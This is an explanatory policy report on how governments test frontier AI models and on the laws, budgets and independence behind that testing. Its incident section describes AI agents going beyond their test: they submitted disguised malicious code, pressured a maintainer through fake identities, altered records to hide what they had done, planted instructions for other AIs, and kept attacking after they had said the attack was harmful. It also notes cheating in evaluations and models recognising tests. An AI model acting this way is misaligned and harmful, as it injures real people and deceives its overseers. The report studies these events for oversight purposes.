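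Much of the published testing after release covers Chinese open-weight models, which anyone can examine without the developer's permission. CAISI has assessed DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.2, and in July 2026 it published a joint assessment with AISI of Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. They found that Kimi K3 was worse at hacking than the leading American closed models. Such comparisons help governments judge how soon an ability will spread, but they rarely lead to fixes.

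The tests of GPT-6.2 Astra are harder to classify because they measured the model with its safeguards off. Even after release, they didn't measure the system that customers use. AISI's comparison of jailbreak times measured working safeguards, but the Trends Report doesn't specify whether testers examined the two systems before or after release. The published record therefore contains many measurements of what models can do and far fewer of how a deployed system holds up over time.

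### Repairs to OpenAI's and Anthropic's safeguards

In 2025 AISI and CAISI worked with OpenAI and Anthropic to find and fix weaknesses in the companies' safeguards. AISI wrote that both companies gave in-depth access, including non-public tools and details of how the safeguards worked. A tester with those details can look for gaps between the layers of defense instead of guessing what the layers are.

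AISI referred readers to the companies' posts for an account of the work. Government testers found the weaknesses, but most public information about the repairs comes from the companies that made them. An outsider tracking a flaw from start to finish would need to know when the tester reported it, when a repair reached users, and whether the repair worked when retested. The Trends Report doesn't give this information for any of the jailbreaks it counts.

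AISI might be able to publish more without helping attackers by giving each weakness a number and releasing only the dates and the result of the retest. It has already been exploring with the NCSC how far the software industry's methods of reporting flaws could work for AI safeguards.

### The July 2026 incident

The most detailed public record of a finding and a retest came from a test that went wrong. In July 2026 AISI was comparing an existing cyber range with a new one, running seven models on them a total of 122 times. It had given the agents access to the open internet so they could download tools as a human attacker would, and had switched off the filters that normally block hacking.

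AISI's *Incident Report* lists 19 actions against real people and organizations, in 10 of the runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in nine of its 43 runs. GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 runs.

The main Mythos 5 run lasted more than 30 hours. Chaos Labs' *When Cyber Agents Go Off-Script* describes how the agent failed to find a way into the simulated target, then searched GitHub, a code-sharing site, for names connected with the target. A real project's name contained one of the keywords. That led the agent to another developer, whose email address shared a term with the range's internal records. The agent concluded from these coincidences that both developers were part of the exercise.

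The agent then hid malicious code in what looked like an ordinary bug fix and submitted it to the project. It created fake identities to pressure the maintainer, who decides which changes to accept, into approving it. When someone challenged the submission in public, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless and considered starting again under a new identity. It also sent files and messages to real people and planted hidden instructions for AI coding assistants.

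The maintainer rejected the code. A member of the public who suspected it was malicious opened it in an isolated environment. AISI found no resulting harm, but wrote that in several cases harm was only narrowly avoided, and that this depended on people being alert.

One agent also left messages on GitHub offering to collaborate with agents in other runs, and those agents found and reused its accounts and files. The runs were therefore not independent. One agent's behavior may have made the others more likely to misbehave, so nine out of 43 can't be treated as an ordinary failure rate.

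The actions began on July 25, and AISI noticed them on July 28, when its security staff saw data leaving through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. AISI stopped the runs and isolated the machines within an hour of the alert.

Several decisions and mistakes made the attack possible. AISI had not told the agents to stay away from real people or limited what they could do online, and nobody was monitoring the runs live. In some runs, a configuration error made the task appear to have no permitted solution. The error doesn't fully explain the behavior, because some agents attacked even with the correct instructions.

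AISI also acknowledged that it had accepted the risk of giving earlier models internet access and hadn't reconsidered quickly enough as models improved. It did have some warning. In April it reported that an agent in one of its closed environments had worked out AISI's name and a human operator's identity. A week before the alert, it reported cheating in all of its hacking evaluations.

AISI paused its riskiest hacking tests. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) announced on October 1 that most testing could resume, after three changes:

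- Tighter controls limit what agents can reach on the internet, and staff have to justify granting access.
- Monitoring during a run can flag or block actions outside the exercise.
- Staff check that each task has a permitted solution and plan for a model that tries to go beyond its instructions.

The pause lasted about nine weeks, more than a third of the interval between half-yearly tests. A law requiring such tests would need to specify whether an old result stays valid during a pause or another tester takes over. The new controls may also affect comparisons with earlier results, since an agent with limited internet access can't do everything a real attacker can.

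### What the replay found

Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, tested whether better information would have stopped the attack. During a long task, an agent continues from a summary of its earlier work. The researchers took the summary from just before Mythos 5 submitted the malicious code and added up to 16 pieces of evidence that the maintainer was a real person outside the exercise. They let the model continue from there while a simulator generated the results of its commands, so that nothing reached the real internet.

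With about four additions, Mythos 5 usually answered, when asked directly, that the attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. But it continued the attack in every run, even with all 16 additions. When the researchers also added a section prohibiting the attack, it still attacked in 3 of 25 runs. With so few runs, the true rate could be anywhere from about 3% to 31%.

Six of the seven models in this part of the study often attacked in situations where they said, when asked, that attacking would cause harm. A government relying on question-and-answer tests could therefore have concluded that these models understood the limits and would respect them. The size of the gap between what the models said and what they did depended on the question. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, they found clear evidence of a gap in three models.

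Mythos 5 often justified its actions with bad inferences. For example, it took a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant as evidence that the maintainer was an AI, though many human programmers use such files. Depending on the model, only 11% to 57% of the runs that included an attack contained any explicit reasoning about harm to real people or systems.

The replay also served as a retest of newer models, but its result is hard to interpret. Claude Opus 5.5 didn't attack in any of the replays. It also showed more awareness that someone might be testing its alignment, which Järviniemi and colleagues think may partly explain the improvement. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that AISI and Anthropic disagree about whether better training or test recognition was responsible. If test recognition was mostly responsible,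 Opus 5.5 could pass the retest and still have the underlying failure.

The researchers left GPT-6 Astra out of the replay because it recognized simulations too often. In separate simulations, AISI found that Astra attempted this kind of attack more often than earlier OpenAI models.

AISI and Anthropic each published an analysis, and a few researchers at both organizations could read the uncensored transcripts. AISI is also sharing those transcripts with METR for independent review. Letting several groups check the same evidence is a good precedent for routine testing, where outside readers usually have only one organization's account.

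### What testing added and what it missed

The record supports a modest conclusion that government testers find real weaknesses and developers repair at least some of them. Few cases can be followed all the way through:

| What testers found | What happened next | Evidence from a retest |
|---|---|---|
| Universal jailbreaks in every system | Companies added defenses and repaired some attacks | One later system took 40 times as long to break |
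| Weaknesses in OpenAI's and Anthropic's safeguards in 2025 | The companies described their repairs | AISI gave no separate count of successful repairs |
| Mythos 5's attacks on real people | Anthropic released newer models | Opus 5.5 didn't attack, but may have recognized the test |
| Weak controls in AISI's own testing | AISI added restrictions and monitoring | Most testing resumed, and METR's review is planned |

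The record doesn't show how many of these problems the companies would have found anyway. Anthropic had identified the first of its own break-ins, including the one by Mythos 5, four days before AISI's alert. It would therefore have learned without AISI's help that the model could attack real targets, though AISI's incident also revealed the fake identities and the pressure on a real person.

The tests of Astra also overlapped with other work. Before Astra's release, OpenAI announced that it couldn't rule out that the model met its "Critical" threshold for hacking, which a model meets if, for example, it can devise and carry out new attacks on well-defended targets when given only a general goal. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reported that the success rate on its easy hacking challenges rose from 14% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 63% for Astra, and on the hard ones from 17% to 39%. Neither model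 solved any of the most difficult challenges. AISI's later result was stronger evidence of what the models could do to a whole network, but the earlier findings had already pointed to a large improvement.

Confirmation is still useful because assurance requires an outside check. But a government deciding how much to spend on testing also needs to know how many additional flaws the testing finds.

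One way to find out would be for the company to give a third party a sealed list of known flaws before the government starts testing. Suppose the company lists 40 flaws and the government finds 25, of which 10 are on the company's list. The other 15 are new to the company. The capture-recapture method gives an estimate of about 100 flaws in total (40 × 25 / 10). The two sides have found 55 of them, so they have probably missed at least 45.

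The company might have learned of some of the new flaws later without the government's help. Testers could measure how much their reports add by running a small trial limited to minor flaws. Suppose they have 60, report a random half at once and wait two months to report the others. If the company repairs 24 of the first 30 in that time but only 9 of the others, early reporting led to about 15 more repairs. Testers would have to report serious flaws immediately, so the trial couldn't measure the benefit for those.

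A government could also measure what the tests miss by reviewing every serious incident after release. Reviewers would check whether the flaw was already present in the version tested and whether the tests covered it. If 20 incidents came from flaws that were already present, and the tests didn't cover 12 of those flaws, the government should probably widen the tests before repeating them more often. Incidents would reveal only flaws that had caused visible harm, so testers would still need planted flaws to estimate how often they miss the rest.

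## Who has the power, staff and independence to test

Almost every government test described so far happened because a company agreed to it, and the company could refuse the next one. A recurring program therefore needs a legal right of access. It also needs staff who know how to use that access and can report their findings without losing their funding or jobs.

### Legal powers

The European Union has the strongest powers now in force. Article 92 of the EU AI Act lets the AI Office evaluate a general-purpose model if the company's documents don't show whether it is complying with the Act. The office can also evaluate a model to investigate a risk to the EU as a whole, especially after a warning from the Act's scientific panel. It can ask for access to the model through an API or other technical means, including source code. The Commission can then require the company to reduce the risk,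 or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. Since August 2, 2026, it has also been able to fine companies up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

The Commission's first known steps followed the break-ins by AI agents. By mid-October it had reportedly asked OpenAI and Anthropic how they contain and test their models, and Bloomberg reported on December 4 that it planned to open formal investigations as soon as that month. Some lawyers argue that the Act doesn't cover such tests because it exempts research. Article 92 also sets no schedule, so a model that raises no concerns might never be examined a second time. The Act doesn't explicitly call for audits of companies' own evaluations, according to Fortune's *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute* (2026). Under the Code of Practice that accompanies the Act, however, makers of models with systemic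 risks are expected to give outside evaluators free access.

In the United States, Executive Order 14409 of June 2, 2026 set up a voluntary testing process. It directs the Treasury Secretary and the heads of CISA and the National Security Agency (NSA) to develop classified tests of how good models are at hacking. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), the government asks participating companies for up to 30 days of access to any model above a secret threshold, before its first release to "trusted partners" such as operators of critical infrastructure. Thirty days is probably enough for a thorough test, but the order provides for only one test, which takes place before release and covers only hacking.

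CBS News (2026) reported that the White House finalized its voluntary testing framework in August but hadn't published it by September 10. Outsiders therefore couldn't check what the companies had agreed to. In September, President Trump asked leading AI companies for "tremendous self-policing" under a voluntary safety pact. His administration hasn't explained how it will monitor whether they comply, according to an Associated Press story carried by ABC News.

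The UK's AISI has no power to compel a company to do anything, so its access depends on the companies' consent.

American states have concentrated on disclosure. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* (2026) compares California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315, which was then awaiting the governor's signature. All three require large developers to publish a safety framework that explains how they identify and reduce catastrophic risks. Only the Illinois bill also requires independent outside audits, and it has no system for licensing auditors. Developers must report serious safety incidents within 15 days in California and 72 hours in New York. Testers could use these reports to decide when to re-examine a model.

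Congress has a stronger proposal before it, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026). The table includes it for comparison:

| Law or body | Who checks the company | What they can see | How often | After a bad result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 92 | The AI Office or experts it appoints | The model, including source code | When the office sees a need | Required changes, withdrawal, fines |
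| US Executive Order 14409 | Federal agencies, if the company takes part | Models above a secret threshold for hacking ability | Once, before release | No published consequence |
| AISI | AISI, if the company agrees | Whatever the company agrees to | No legal schedule | Advice and publication |
| California, New York and Illinois | An outside auditor under the Illinois bill only | Mainly safety frameworks and incident reports | Companies review their frameworks yearly | Fines for breaking the law |
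| FRONTIER Act, large developers | An auditor the company hires | Records, staff and systems | Yearly | Publication; fines for breaking its own framework |
| FRONTIER Act, largest developers | Also a licensed verifier the company hires | The same | At least every six months | A written response; suspension if catastrophe is imminent |

### What the FRONTIER Act would require

Republicans Jay Obernolte and Scott Franklin proposed the bill on July 23, 2026, and Democrat Lori Trahan was among its original cosponsors, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). The bill will expire with the current Congress in early January 2027 unless Congress passes it first, though its sponsors could reintroduce it.

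The bill defines a "large" developer as one that, over the previous three years, took in more than $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI. These developers would have to publish a safety framework, follow it, and hire an outside auditor every year to check that they had. Neither the developer nor the auditor could have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's pay couldn't depend on the result, but the auditor wouldn't need a license.

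Checking whether a company followed its own framework is different from testing its model. Suppose the framework promises that staff will run a set of biology questions before each release and delay the release if the model scores above 80%. The auditor finds that staff ran the questions, the model scored 71% and an executive signed the form, so the company has complied. But a compliance audit doesn't have to examine whether the questions were good, whether the model failed some on purpose, or whether 80% was the right limit.

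"Very large" developers would also have to hire an independent verification organization, a private body licensed by a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security. These are developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years. The verifier would judge whether the company's framework, governance, monitoring and repairs were good enough, including for models that only its own staff use.

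Even this bill doesn't explicitly require anyone to test a model. A verifier could do so, since it would have a right to access the company's systems, records and staff. It would also have to describe its benchmarks and methods when applying for a license. Whether deployed models got regular tests would depend on the licensing rules and on each verifier's plan.

The verifier would also have to decide whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, which is the bill's standard for acceptable risk reduction. Testing alone can't settle this, because two verifiers could agree that criminals have a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing a disaster with a model and still disagree about whether faster drug research justifies that risk. Under the bill, a private firm would be the first to make this largely political judgment.

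After receiving a report, the company would have 14 days to describe the repairs it had made or planned, and the verifier would have seven days to give an opinion on them. The Under Secretary could order an extra assessment to check whether the company had made the repairs. This would be close to a retest, which most of the government record so far lacks.

The bill is weakest when a company declines to make a repair. The company could be fined up to $1 million a day for withholding access or skipping a report, but the bill sets no fine for rejecting the verifier's advice. Later regulations could make some repairs compulsory. If the verifier saw an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have to tell the Commerce Secretary within 72 hours, and the Secretary could restrict or suspend the model. For a serious flaw that posed no such risk, the government would have little leverage besides publicity.

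### What changed from the earlier draft

Obernolte and Trahan had released a broader discussion draft, the Great American AI Act, in June. It would have required every large developer to have a licensed verifier check every six months whether the developer followed its framework and whether the framework was adequate. The Office of Representative Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary Great American Artificial Intelligence Act (Discussion Draft)* puts the threshold for a large developer at $500 million in revenue.

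For a developer that earns $1 billion a year and has spent $3 billion on AI in three years, the draft would have required twice-yearly assessments by a licensed verifier. The later bill would require only a yearly compliance audit by an unlicensed firm. Company size is a reasonable guide to how many people a failure might affect, but a smaller company can still build a dangerous model.

The licensed assessments would also start slowly. If Congress passed the bill in January 2027, the licensing rules would be due in July 2027. If the Under Secretary issued the first license in January 2028, the largest companies would have until January 2029 to hire a verifier, whose first report might not arrive until July 2029.

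The bill would stop states from imposing new duties on developers in several areas, including outside audits. States could therefore lose the power to require audits well before the federal verifiers had produced any reports. The draft's limits on state law would have expired after three years, but the bill's have no end date. The word "new" leaves it unclear how far the ban would apply to laws that states have already passed.

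### Money and staff

CAISSI gets $10 million a year, about one-eighth of its British counterpart's budget, the AP reported in November. That is very little for work that needs specialists AI companies also want to hire. If each specialist cost $400,000 a year in pay and overheads, the whole budget would cover 25 people and no computing. METR's assessment of Anthropic was about half a year's work for one person. Repeating it for a dozen developers twice a year would occupy 12 of those 25 people, not counting any direct testing of models.

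The June draft would have authorized $100 million a year for the center from 2027 to 2029 and let it pay technical experts above the normal federal scale. The FRONTIER Act contains neither provision. OpenAI, one of the companies the center tests, has asked policymakers to give the center more money and support.

The center has also lost two directors. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reports that the White House removed Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, four days after he became director in April 2026, partly because of the administration's hostility toward Anthropic. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned after three months (Stanciuc, 2026, *Head of America’s AI safety agency resigns after three months*). The head of NIST has since served as acting director. Turnover especially harms repeated testing because someone has to remember why the last team chose a method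 and what a company promised to fix.

Classified tests also require cleared staff and secure rooms and computers. The NSA has these, while CAISI leads unclassified evaluations. The government could add capacity without building new facilities by using federally funded research and development centers, which are nonprofit bodies that do technical work for it under long contracts. The Federation of American Scientists names several candidates, including MIT's Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute, and notes that they already have secure facilities and technical staff.

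### Political independence

CAISI is moving closer to the White House. Two former officials told the AP that its staff had been asked to report informally to a White House office. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report by The Information that three senior officials from the center would answer to Michael Kratsios, the president's science and technology adviser, and Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director. Six months earlier, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had reportedly invited the two men to help manage the center.

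Critics fear the administration might change or suppress findings to please the technology industry. Supporters think a center close to the president could gain influence and perhaps money. Both could be right, since an office that reports to the president may get companies' attention more easily but have trouble publishing results that make the president's policy look bad.

The center signed testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026 (Axios, *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*, 2026). Later that month the Commerce Department removed the details from its website without explanation, according to Transformer, and in June the administration stopped the center from publishing its model assessments.

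Members of both parties objected. Ted Budd, a Republican senator, asked the White House to let the center publish as much as possible. He argued in *CAISI Letter* (2026) that open findings help other researchers and that the center's reports had warned businesses about security flaws in Chinese models. Khanna, a Democratic congressman, complained in an August letter, *Khanna Letter to Commerce on CAISI* (2026), that results were no longer being published.

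The halt wasn't complete. NIST's *CAISI Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) covers work the center finished on July 8, and NIST later listed the joint assessment of Kimi K3 and an entry on another Chinese model, GLM-5.3. It lists no assessment of an American model from that period. Most of the models in the center's earlier published assessments were also Chinese, so the absence doesn't prove that the administration began hiding results about American companies. But while the public can read that Kimi K3's safeguards failed to stop it from attempting cyberattacks, CAISI has published no comparable recent report on the models most Americans use.

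The Federation of American Scientists objects that, under the executive order, the NSA's director helps set the threshold for a covered model and also decides which models meet it. If the threshold were too high, dangerous models would fall below it and nobody outside the process could notice. Budd points out that the director also decides when to share assessments with developers and researchers. A developer might therefore never see the finding it needs to fix its model.

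AISI has steadier support at home, but most of the models it wants to test belong to American companies. It has already gone 17 days without early access to new American models, and a bigger budget wouldn't have helped. Its standard tests take one or two weeks, so a company could have launched a model in those 17 days before AISI had run any tests.

### Who should do the work?

The best argument for private verifiers is speed. They can match industry pay, hire without waiting for Congress to pass a budget, and specialize in subjects such as biology or hacking. Several firms can also work at once, and a change of government doesn't remove all their leaders.

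The usual objection is that a company will choose a lenient verifier. The FRONTIER Act tries to prevent this through licensing. An applicant would have to show that it is independent of the AI industry, and a licensed verifier could lose its license if its methods became obsolete. It could also lose the license if a model it had verified turned out to be inadequately protected, unless it had reported the weakness and the company had failed to act. That would give verifiers a good reason to report weaknesses, but it might also encourage them to list every minor one to protect themselves, which could make the serious ones easy to miss.

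The license would matter all the more because the bill protects verifiers from almost all lawsuits over catastrophes, which leaves the Under Secretary as almost the only person who can punish a bad verifier. Victims of a careless assessment could sue only over a death or serious injury caused by the verifier's willful misconduct, and they would have to meet a high standard of proof. The protection may be necessary to get the market started, because few firms would otherwise risk a claim for billions of dollars.

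Licensing also leaves the company choosing and paying its own checker. That arrangement produced false reports in Gujarat before the trial there changed it. Some developers accept that this is a problem. Fathom, which promotes private verifiers, reports in *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream* that Anthropic has called for licensed evaluators, pooled funding and safeguards against developers shopping for the evaluator they prefer.

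Public bodies have a better claim to decide how much risk the public should accept, because voters can hold a government responsible for that decision. They also have access to secret intelligence and have no clients to lose. CAISI's year shows the risk of relying on a single public body, since one administration could replace its director, stop its reports and change whom its staff answered to. Congress could reduce that risk by giving the director a fixed term and requiring the center to publish results on a timetable. The Federation of American Scientists argues that recent Supreme Court decisions have made it harder for federal agencies to stay independent. If so, those protections would be weaker than they once were.

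Research centers that the government funds but doesn't run directly are a possible compromise. The Federation of American Scientists' *A National AI Laboratory to Support the Administration's AI Agenda* argues that a new center for the Commerce Department could compete with industry for staff while staying free of commercial interests. The federation's October paper proposes that existing centers check the NSA's standards. Those centers' contracts restrict outside work, so they don't depend on AI developers for money.

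These centers depend on the agency that sponsors them. A center that gets most of its income from the Defense Department may hesitate to tell the NSA, which is part of that department, that its test is bad. A second assessor also takes time. If it needed 10 of the 30 days companies allow before release, the government's own testers would have 20. Still, somebody outside the NSA could catch its mistakes without secret material becoming public.

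A funding clearinghouse would deal with the commercial problem more directly. *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (Garcia and Siegel Singh, Federation of American Scientists, 2026) proposes a federal body that would accredit private auditors, collect fees from AI companies and assign an auditor to each job. A company could then no longer reward a lenient auditor with more work. But the fee system would be optional, so a company that expected a bad report could stay out. Government departments could discourage this by buying only from companies that take part.

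The clearinghouse would also be open to political pressure because the government would oversee it, though an official who wanted to soften a result would have to influence several auditors instead of one agency. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* suggests putting the money in a fund outside government, and cites the AI Safety Fund, which the nonprofit Meridian Institute ran independently. To receive money, assessors would have to show a record of red-teaming and good internal security. The article also recommends the "four-eyes principle", under which a second person checks each important judgment.

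These approaches can be combined. A public body could hold the legal right of access, run the secret tests and decide what to do about the results, while private teams did most of the other work, assigned by an independent fund. The public body would still need enough experts of its own to tell good private work from bad, and $10 million a year probably wouldn't pay for them.

### Can secret tests build public trust?

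One objection to the American approach is that secret tests give the public no reason for confidence. People can't tell a model that passed from one that nobody tested, and researchers can't check whether the test was any good. The AP contrasts this with car safety, where federal researchers crash cars into walls and publish the results.

There are reasonable arguments for secrecy. A detailed report on a model's hacking ability could help a criminal choose a model and a target, whereas a crash report doesn't help anyone cause a crash. Developers could also train their models on published test questions. And a secret test can still protect people if the company fixes the problems the test reveals.

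That defense is a reason to withhold the questions and the details of attacks, but not to hide whether a government tested a model at all. The government could at least publish the date, the version and the general subjects covered. A research center with security clearance could serve as the second team that checks the withheld evidence. The public would still have to trust two institutions, but that is better than trusting one whose work nobody checks.

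### Does compulsory testing become licensing?

Another objection is that mandatory testing will turn into a requirement to get permission before releasing a model. Companies can ignore a bad result that has no consequences, but if a bad result can stop a release, the tester has a veto over new models, and officials may use it to protect favored companies or punish others. Large companies can also afford audits more easily than their smaller rivals can.

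Parts of the FRONTIER Act resemble licensing. A large developer couldn't develop, deploy or operate an advanced model without filing a statement about its ownership and paying a fee. The Secretary's emergency orders could last 45 days before a final order had to replace them, which is a serious loss for a company about to release a model. In an extreme case, the Secretary could issue an emergency order without advance notice. Until the final order, courts could review the emergency order only on constitutional grounds.

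But the statement is a registration, and the bill doesn't let officials refuse it because they dislike the model. The company can release a model without waiting for a verifier's approval, and the government must show that an emergency order is justified. The company can ask for a hearing, which must produce a decision within 30 days. A final order expires after 90 days unless the Secretary makes a new finding. The company therefore normally decides whether to release a model, whereas a true licensing system would prohibit release until an official approved it.

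The bill also limits the burden on small companies by letting the Under Secretary raise the thresholds for computing power, revenue and spending but not lower them, so officials couldn't gradually extend the rules to every startup. This could become a problem as training becomes more efficient, because a company might build an equally dangerous model with less computing power than the bill's threshold of 10^26 operations. The company would then avoid both the yearly audit and the licensed verifier until Congress changed the law.
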